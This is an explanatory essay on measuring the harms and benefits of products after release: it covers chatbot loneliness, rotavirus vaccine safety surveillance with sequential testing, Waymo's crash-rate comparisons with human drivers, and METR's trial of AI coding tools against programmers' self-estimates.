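The last harm could be the largest. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and it raises the share who are lonely from 20% to 21%. It has made 100,000 people lonely, but another two million users would have been lonely anyway. Few of these lonely users would think to file a report, and those who did could not know whether the chatbot had made them lonely.

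Disproportionality analysis would not help much, because it compares reports about one product with reports about the others in the same database. If every chatbot made people slightly lonelier, complaints about loneliness would make up a similar share of the reports for each, and the ratio between those shares would stay near 1. To detect the effect, analysts would have to compare chatbot users with non-users, and non-users don't file reports about chatbots.

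Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, want developers, hospitals or outside groups to collect users' reports about a particular AI system and look for patterns in them. They point out that this already happens informally on social media, where complaints helped expose a harmful ChatGPT update in 2025. That fault affected many kinds of user and produced funny or alarming screenshots, but complaints about a fault that affects a small group or makes a dull post may never spread.

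Dai and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released the GPT-4o model in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost at once, but could not have worked out from the posts how many people were using ChatGPT this way or whether the new model caused the increase.

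## Rotavirus vaccines: repeated testing as data arrive

Spontaneous reports did not reveal the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, but they did reveal a much rarer harm from RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA approved RotaShield in August 1998. According to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, by July 1999 there were 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Davis (2013) recounts in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that more than 500,000 infants had received it, and that later studies found over 20 times the usual risk of intussusception 3 to 14 days after vaccination. That amounted to one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants.

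Because of RotaShield, the makers of its two successors ran unusually large trials, with more than 60,000 infants each. Merck's trial of RotaTeq enrolled about 70,000 infants at over 500 sites in 11 countries, mainly to look for intussusception (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). The relative risk of intussusception was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4) for RotaTeq and 0.85 (0.30 to 2.42) for GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix, neither of which was evidence of harm.

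The trials were big enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, but not one a tenth as large. If a vaccine causes 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, the expected number of extra cases among the 35,000 or so vaccinated infants in Merck's trial would be about half a case. To expect even ten, Merck would have had to vaccinate nearly 700,000 infants. Even pooled trials are too small to detect a risk this low. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2019) combined 25 trials of various rotavirus vaccines and found no increase in risk. But among its 104,647 vaccinated infants, such a vaccine would be expected to cause only one or two extra cases, on top of dozens that would have happened anyway.

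### Two monitoring systems

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations. It links each person's vaccinations to later diagnoses. In 2013 it covered 9.2 million people, about 3% of the US population.

Between May 2006 and May 2008, infants in the VSD received 207,621 doses of RotaTeq, and researchers tested the accumulating data every week. *Real-time surveillance to assess risk of intussusception and other adverse events* (2010) reports five diagnoses of intussusception within 30 days of a dose, compared with 6.75 expected from earlier rates. The weekly tests never signalled an increased risk of intussusception. Medical records confirmed two of the five cases.

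There were already hints of a problem. By September 2007, doctors and parents had reported 160 cases of intussusception after RotaTeq. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, that was no more than the background rate would produce over three weeks, but the cases clustered in the first week after vaccination. Studies in Australia, Mexico and Brazil then found a small excess of cases after one or both of the new vaccines. In response, the FDA started a larger study in PRISM, the vaccine programme of its Sentinel system.

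Sentinel uses data that health insurers and other organisations already hold. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013), in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, used claims from three insurers covering 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq. They compared the risk of intussusception in the same infants between days 1 to 7 after the dose, when they suspected the vaccine might cause it, and days 22 to 42, when any effect should have passed. This self-controlled design removes confounding by anything that stays constant, such as an infant's sex or a chronic illness.

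Five infants had intussusception in the first week after a first dose and three had it in a later 21-day period, so the daily rate was five times as high in the first week. But infants are a few weeks older in the later period, and the background rate rises steeply with age, from 12 cases per 100,000 infants a year at nine weeks old to 62 at about six months. Adjusting for age raised the relative risk to 9.1 (2.2 to 39). Yih and colleagues estimated that RotaTeq caused 1.1 extra cases per 100,000 first doses in the first week, or 1.5 over the first three weeks.

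The VSD was very unlikely to detect such a small excess in its first two years. Only 42% of its doses, about 87,000, were first doses, so PRISM's estimate implies roughly one extra case. Most of the excess came in the week after the first dose, but the VSD researchers counted cases for 30 days after every dose, so they would have had to detect that extra case on top of nearly seven they expected anyway.

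Size does not fully explain why the two systems' results differed. By March 2013 the VSD had recorded 493,560 first doses of RotaTeq, almost as many as PRISM. Weintraub (2013), in *Rotavirus Vaccines and Intussusception in the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, reported four cases in the week after a first dose, against 1.52 expected. This excess of about 0.5 per 100,000 was not statistically significant, while PRISM's was, but it falls within PRISM's range of 0.3 to 2.7, so the two estimates did not really conflict.

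PRISM's result depended on eight infants, so it was also sensitive to how cases were counted and how age was adjusted for. Insurance codes alone were a poor guide to who had intussusception. Reviewers confirmed only 46% of the suspected cases whose medical records they obtained, and could not get records for another 22%. When Yih and colleagues counted all the doubtful and unchecked cases as real and used a different age adjustment, the relative risk fell to 2.6 and was no longer significant. The foreign studies make the finding much more credible. According to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, studies in several high- and middle-income countries found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, and the vaccines remained recommended because their benefits outweighed this risk.

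### A test for repeated looks

PRISM's investigators made their comparison after all the data had been collected. The VSD's weekly testing can give an earlier warning, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a vaccine is harmless, a conventional test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If researchers tested each week's new cases separately for a year, they would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). The risk is lower if they test all the data collected so far each week, because each data set is mostly the same as the last one. Even so, 50 evenly spaced tests would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 32%.

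A sequential test uses a higher threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period of monitoring. The VSD first used one that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which compares the hypothesis of no added risk with a specific alternative, such as a doubling of risk. Davis, who helped to build the system, reports that for one new vaccine the test gave opposite results depending on whether the alternative was a 20% increase or a doubling.

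Suppose, for example, that researchers expect 200 cases and observe 240. These data are about 43 times as probable if the risk has risen by 20% as if it has not risen. But they are far more probable under no increase than under a doubling, so a researcher who had chosen to test for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was safe.

The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by letting the data choose the alternative. In his maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, c is the number of cases observed so far and μ is the number expected without any added risk. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a relative risk of r makes the data

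e^((1 − r)μ) × r^c

times as probable as no added risk does. This ratio is largest when r = c/μ. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = c ln(c/μ) + μ − c when c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise.

With 3 expected cases and 8 observed, the LLR is 8 ln(8/3) + 3 − 8, or about 2.85. With 10 observed, it is about 5.04. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give a threshold of 3.47 for monitoring that continues until 10 cases are expected, so ten observed cases would produce a signal but eight would not. The sequential test needs nine cases to signal, two more than a single conventional test would need for significance, because it allows the data to be checked at any time.

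Longer monitoring creates more chances of a false alarm, so it requires a higher threshold, which is 3.63 for 20 expected cases. In its basic form, the test can signal after a single case if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least three to six cases before signalling, which allows a lower threshold and makes the test more likely to detect a real doubling of risk.

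The VSD's weekly test did detect a risk with Rotarix. After 207,955 doses, six cases had occurred within a week of vaccination, compared with 0.716 expected. The LLR was 7.47, far above the threshold of 2.565. PRISM had data on only half as many Rotarix doses, and its main analysis of the vaccine was inconclusive. Each system therefore detected a risk that the other had missed or left uncertain.

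The Rotarix data also show how much the result depends on the risk window, the period after exposure in which researchers count cases. From day 8 to day 30, four cases occurred, against 3.04 expected. If the researchers had counted all 30 days, as in the first RotaTeq study, they would have found 10 cases against 3.76 expected, and the LLR would have been only 3.5.

### How long a signal takes

Kulldorff and Silva also calculated how long the test takes to signal. They measured time in expected cases, which researchers can convert into weeks:

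weeks to signal ≈ expected cases needed / (people newly exposed each week × background risk in the window).

The table applies this to a product that 10,000 people start using each week. Monitoring continues until the number of expected cases reaches 50, and a signal requires at least three observed cases.

| True relative risk | Expected cases needed, on average | Weeks if the background risk is 10 per 100,000 | Weeks if it is 1 per 100,000 |
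|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.8 | 20 | 198 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8 | 85 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1–2 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.3 | Less than 1 | 3 |

In the top row, the test signals only 83% of the time, and the averages cover only the occasions when it does. These times halve if twice as many people start using the product each week. Detection actually takes longer, because researchers must wait for the risk window to pass and for the diagnoses to reach them.

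For a given relative risk, the test detects a common harm sooner than a rare one, but for a given number of added cases, it detects the rare one sooner. If a product adds 10 cases per 100,000 people to a background risk of 1 per 100,000, the relative risk is 11 and the signal comes in about three weeks. With a background of 20, the relative risk is 1.5 and the signal takes ten weeks. With a background of 200, it would take more than three years.

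Weekly testing might not have detected the problem with RotaShield any sooner than spontaneous reports did. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) ran the old data through the test as if they were arriving week by week. The log-likelihood ratio crossed the threshold in May 1999, in about the 16th week, around when people began to notice the reports.

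The VSD's advantage is greater when a harm is less distinctive. A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused seizures, mostly from fever, but the older measles vaccine was already known to cause them. In VSD surveillance, seizures were about twice as common in children given the combined vaccine as in those given the same protection in two separate injections (relative risk 1.98, 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose.

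### When the comparison is wrong

In January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced a possible link between Pfizer-BioNTech's updated COVID-19 vaccine and ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) in people aged 65 and over. The vaccine was bivalent, meaning it targeted two versions of the virus. The VSD had found more strokes in the first 21 days after vaccination than in a comparison group of people vaccinated earlier. The excess shrank and was no longer statistically significant as more data arrived, according to *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events*. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency found no increase in their own databases, and neither did a French analysis, as *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration in patients aged 65 years* reports.

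Unusually few strokes in the comparison group may partly explain the signal, because a low comparison rate makes a normal rate look high. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* notes that from day 22 to day 42, vaccinated people appeared to have fewer strokes than people who had not had the vaccine. The signal was probably a false alarm, but it was still useful because it prompted researchers to check other data within weeks.

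More data can correct a chance fluctuation like this, but they make a systematic error worse. When Davis and colleagues tested their system on old records, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from trials. The health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. When the researchers controlled for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

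If the expected rate is only 5% too low, maxSPRT will signal after roughly 3,600 expected cases even when the product is harmless. That would rarely matter for intussusception, because that many cases would take decades to accumulate. But if 20% of people are lonely, a chatbot study would reach that number with about 18,000 users. For a product with a billion users, a sequential test offers almost no protection against false alarms about common problems, because most of those alarms will come from bias rather than chance.

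Researchers in the OHDSI network therefore combine maxSPRT with empirical calibration, their method of measuring bias with harmless drugs. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the combined method. The combination makes small real harms harder to detect, as calibration does in a single study.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests also assume that the data used in earlier tests stay fixed. But real records can change, because diagnoses can arrive late and data holders revise their files. An AI company would have the same problem if it reclassified past conversations with a better detector, because its count of failures could jump without any change in the model.

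### What an AI version would need

To use a system like the VSD, researchers need to know when each person was exposed, whether the outcome occurred, how soon after exposure to look for it, and how often it would occur without the exposure. Some uses of AI meet these requirements much better than others.

| Requirement | Rotavirus vaccine | Update to AI that writes up doctors' appointments | AI companion |
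|---|---|---|---|
| Dated exposure | Day of the dose | Day each clinic installs the update | Date of first use, but no separate doses after that |
| Recorded outcome | Hospital diagnosis | Prescription error that a pharmacist corrects | Loneliness or depression, mostly outside the logs |
| Risk window | First week | Days or weeks | Unknown, perhaps years |
| Comparison rate | Same infant three weeks later, or infants in earlier years | Same clinic before the update, or clinics still waiting for it | Hard to find, because people may start when they are unusually lonely |

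The self-controlled design is especially unsuitable for harms that build up. PRISM could use days 22 to 42 as a comparison because the vaccine's effect had passed by then. If an AI companion made someone a little more isolated each month, the later period would contain more of the harm, so early use would appear protective.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that needs only users' reports and each group's share of the users. It checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users. Suppose that teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and the test shows that they make at least 17.5% of the reports, so β is 1.75. If teenagers report harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test can run on many overlapping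 groups at once, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of groups.

Dai and colleagues tried this test on mortgage decisions and on real reports of vaccine side effects. The test found groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used to identify them. It would be useful for finding out whom an AI system treats worst. However, the result depends on an assumption about how willing each group is to report harm, and the reports can't be used to confirm it. If teenagers were simply 1.75 times as willing to complain, there might be no difference in harm. Like disproportionality analysis, the test cannot detect a harm that affects every group equally.

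For social media posts, even the user population is unknown. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which found more emotional use after GPT-4o's release, identified 2,253 posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and 2,926 about using it as a companion, with only 364 about both. A sequential test could have flagged the increase, but μ would have been the expected number of posts, not the expected number of people harmed.

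*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for formal tests of medical AI in place of the occasional manual checks that are common now. It cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release. Under the proposal, a hospital would first test whether its patients, or the relationship between their data and their diagnoses, had changed since before the system's release. If so, it would test whether the system's accuracy had fallen by more than an agreed amount, and then look for the patients most affected.

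This testing would catch a system that gets worse, such as one that reads scans less accurately after a hospital buys a new scanner. It would not catch a system that had been harmful from the start, because it compares the system with its own earlier performance rather than with care provided without AI. Measuring accuracy also requires the correct diagnosis, which may be expensive to obtain or arrive late. If the system misses a tumour, the hospital may not find out for a year or more, and weekly testing cannot shorten that delay. Dolin and colleagues restrict their proposal to systems that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores. They leave out language models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for these simpler systems.

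## Driverless cars: counting harm per mile

A car crash is obvious at once, unlike a missed tumour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers in five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

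Driverless cars may be the AI product whose harms are easiest to measure by observation alone. A crash has a definite time and place, and most injuries show up soon afterwards. Federal rules require companies to report any crash in which someone claims to be hurt or an airbag inflates. The cars log their own mileage, so companies know almost exactly how far they have driven, and the millions of people who drive the same streets without the technology provide a comparison.

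### Building the human benchmark

The method comes from a series of peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They calculated the human benchmark by dividing the number of vehicles in police crash reports by state estimates of the miles people drive. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, and leaves out freeways.

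To be comparable with a driverless fleet's crash rate, the human rate has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless fleet's rate is calculated the second way, because its mileage does not include the other car's. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

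Some streets are also more dangerous than others. Suppose people do half their driving downtown, where there are six injury crashes per million miles, and half in the suburbs, where there are two. The city's average is four. If a driverless fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

A fleet with a rate of 4.5 would look worse than human drivers when compared with the city average, but better when compared with the weighted one. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, using small areas of the map. The resulting benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would not represent either city well.

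The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. A federal estimate suggests that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes, so the recorded human rate is 68% of the true one, and Waymo scales it up to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The correction is uncertain because under-reporting may differ from city to city, but most of the gap remains without it.

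Crashes in which an airbag inflated provide a useful check, because Waymo counts them without correcting for under-reporting. Its cars had 82% fewer of these crashes too. This count also helps answer the objection that a driverless taxi is sometimes empty and so has fewer people in it to injure, since the airbags in Waymo's cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

### Testing the comparison

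The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

To account for under-reporting by human drivers, IIHS researchers left the human count unchanged and removed crashes from the companies' reports that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. Until 2025, even scraping a driverless car's underside on the way into a car park officially counted as a crash. The researchers kept 22% of the 736 crashes reported by all the companies. The result depends heavily on their judgement. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting all of them would have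 turned the 68% reduction into an increase of nearly 50%.

Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on few miles. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have fewer crashes overall.

Some confounding remains. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the states publish mileage only as an annual average, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. Its cars are also newer than most, though this seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Confounding could explain the whole difference in injury crashes only if Waymo's miles were more than five times safer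 than other people's miles in the same areas for reasons unrelated to how its cars drive. Far less bias than that produced the false benefit of one-third in the hormone studies.

A harder problem is knowing how passengers would have travelled otherwise. The benchmark averages all drivers, including those who are drunk or exhausted. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with taxi drivers, but no public data on their crashes and mileage would support one.

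Other passengers might have taken a train, so a Waymo mile doesn't always replace a mile of human driving. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile, injury crashes fall when every 100 Waymo miles replace more than 18 miles of human driving. They rise when those 100 miles replace fewer than 18, however little total traffic grows. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%. A crash rate per mile doesn't measure how much human driving Waymo replaces, so it can't be used to tell whether the total number of crashes is rising or falling.

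### Why crash reports cannot rank companies

After excluding minor incidents, IIHS counted 89 crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. These counts do not show which company's cars are safest, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Lin and colleagues warn against ranking systems by their incident counts, using driverless cars as their main example. The federal crash reports can contain duplicates and unverified claims, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. California's reports on disengagements, the occasions when a test car stops driving itself, do include mileage. But a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports record each company's activity and are not meant to compare companies.

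Lin and colleagues consider mileage-based studies like Waymo's stronger evidence, but only for the conditions the studies match. Their argument doesn't undermine the comparison with human drivers in Phoenix. But it does mean we can't conclude from the crash reports that Waymo is safer than Zoox, or from Waymo's record that its cars would do as well in snow, which is rare in its current cities. They also point out that the company with the best data has an interest in the result. Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

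*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. In Waymo's figures, collisions at intersections would make up about 40% of human drivers' injury crashes but are 8% of Waymo's. Researchers can look for a shift like this in any company's reports, and the paper's results are consistent with those of the mileage studies. But the mix doesn't show how often a fleet crashes, because doubling every type of crash would leave it unchanged.

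Changes in reporting rules can also distort trends. The federal reporting order changed in June 2025, and companies no longer have to report some of the most trivial incidents (Waymo 2025, release notes). A company's total could fall even if its driving did not improve. Counts of crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are safer to compare over time, because companies must still report them.

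### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths matter most and are the hardest harm to measure. If a fleet kills people at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

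One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail the test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for harder questions and commoner harms, all at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
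|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if it has none at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the smallest number needed to assess deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The national death rate also includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways, so the right figure for city taxis may be different. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused death or serious injury, whereas human drivers would have had about 57. A large reduction in deaths is therefore likely, unless driverless cars fail in some unusual way that kills people but rarely just injures them.

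Simulation can fill part of this gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a controlled experiment on the software, but it uses only crashes that humans caused, so it leaves out any that only a computer would cause.

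### When the software is replaced

All of these calculations assume that the same driver covers every mile. Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the results of all its releases. Suppose its fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major release every eight weeks. Each release then covers 32 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on that release's death rate is 3 per 32 million miles, or 9.4 per 100 million, which is almost nine times the human rate. If each release is treated as a different driver, the count restarts every eight weeks and never gets near 275 million.

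Injury crashes are common enough to count separately for each release. Over 32 million miles, human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about 21 at their usual rate. If a new release doubled that rate, a sequential test like the one for vaccines would take an average of about 13 million miles, or a little over three weeks, to detect the increase.

The pooled figure is much less sensitive to a change in the newest software. If a fleet drove 240 million miles at 0.6 injury crashes per million and then 32 million at 1.5, the overall reduction would fall only from 84% to 81%, even though the newest software had two and a half times the injury crash rate of the old. Pooling makes sense if each release is at least as safe as the one before, but the pooled rate cannot establish that. Waymo relies on testing each release before it reaches the road. The crash record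 is evidence that this testing has worked so far, which is some reason to trust the next release, but it does not measure that release's safety.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

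None of this affected the 82% reduction, because the comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Even if it had included freeways, and each of the three cars on Route 101 had hit and injured a road worker, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 185, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

An average is a poor summary of this kind of failure because the cars share their software. A flaw in how one Waymo recognises a road closure is probably present in the whole fleet, so several cars can make the same mistake at the same place, whereas one person driving into a closure reveals little about the next driver. The flaw was also hard to fix. Waymo took corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May (Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and then changed the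 software, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), but the cars were entering construction zones again by November.

A handful of incident reports was enough for the DMV to act without a crash rate, because a car driving among road workers is as recognisable a danger as a birth defect that doctors almost never see. The reports came before anyone had been hurt.

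## Programmers using AI: a trial against their own estimates

Driverless car crashes produce police reports and insurance claims, but nobody files a report when an AI tool saves or wastes an hour of someone's work. The easiest way to find out whether a tool saves time is to ask the people who use it. The evaluation group METR tested how well that works by running a randomized trial of AI coding tools and asking the participants how much they thought the tools had helped.

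*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then decided whether they could use AI. Each programmer therefore worked under both conditions, so the comparison did not depend on some programmers being faster than others.

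Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative figure means that AI saved time.

| | Change in task time with AI |
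|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%. But by chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts the programmers made before the coin toss. Becker and colleagues used those forecasts to correct for the difference, which lowered the estimate to 19%.

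### What the programmers could not see

The programmers were good at judging how long a task would take. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for those with it. But they were wrong about whether AI made the work faster or slower, which is much harder to judge because nobody does the same task twice.

If a programmer spends 119 minutes on a task with AI and believes that AI saved 20% of the time, she must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Based on the trial's average slowdown, it would have taken 100 minutes. She knows from experience how long the task took with AI, but she has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

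Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

Asking more programmers would not have removed this bias. The same bias can affect surveys about whether a chatbot has made people happier, since respondents have to guess how they would have felt without the chatbot.

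### Objections to the trial

The sample was very small, and the 16 programmers in it were unusual. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and its output often failed to meet the projects' strict standards. Becker and colleagues think both factors contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier trials found speed-ups on simpler work, including one of 56% for building a basic web server.

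Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Some programmers said they used AI more than usual because they were in a study, but they were slowed about as much as the rest. These checks are weak evidence, because splitting 16 people into subgroups leaves very few in each.

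The programmers also reported their own times. This is less of a problem here because recording how long a task took does not require guessing how long it would have taken otherwise. The investigators could check many of the times against screen recordings, and other ways of measuring time gave a similar slowdown. A programmer who wanted AI to look good would presumably have reported shorter times for tasks done with it, which would have hidden some of the slowdown.

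*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what similar trials might find with other programmers and projects. If results varied as much between trials as they do in medicine and economics, a new trial could plausibly find an effect between a 55% reduction in task time and a 193% increase. The probability of a slowdown would be 66% to 79%. The METR trial is therefore poor evidence about programmers in general, even those using the tools of early 2025. It is better evidence about self-reports, because the same people misjudged AI's effect on the same tasks by about 40 percentage points.

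### Surveys after the trial

METR still uses surveys because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 engineers, researchers, students and managers how much AI had helped them (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question.

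Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but may not matter much to the project. Without AI, the researcher might never have built it, so counting all the hours it would have taken overstates the gain.

Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt the survey. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

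METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the trial made its staff more realistic, though they may have overcorrected. Selection bias is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

Even a biased survey could show a trend if the bias stayed the same. Respondents' estimates of the value gain rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026. But they gave both answers in 2026, so the earlier figure relies on memory, and they may not have made any estimate at the time. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would remove the reliance on memory but would not show whether their bias was changing.

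### A control group that would not give up AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

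*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts that presented this as a finding of an 18% productivity boost. METR itself considered the data too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. (Even a true 18% cut in time would not be an 18% boost, since it would let a programmer do 22% more tasks per hour.)

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

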